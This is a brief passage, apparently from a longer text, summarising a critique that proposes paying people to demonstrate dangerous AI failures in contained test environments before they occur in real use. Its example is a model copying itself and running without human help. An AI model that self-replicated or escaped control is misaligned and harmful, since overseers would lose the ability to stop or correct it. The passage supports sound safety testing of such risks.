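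For worse dangers, the critique suggests paying people to show that a failure is possible before it happens in real use. For example, they might get a model in a controlled environment to copy itself and keep running without human help. Developers could then learn from the failure without anyone being hurt, provided the environment contained the model and was realistic enough for the failure to appear.
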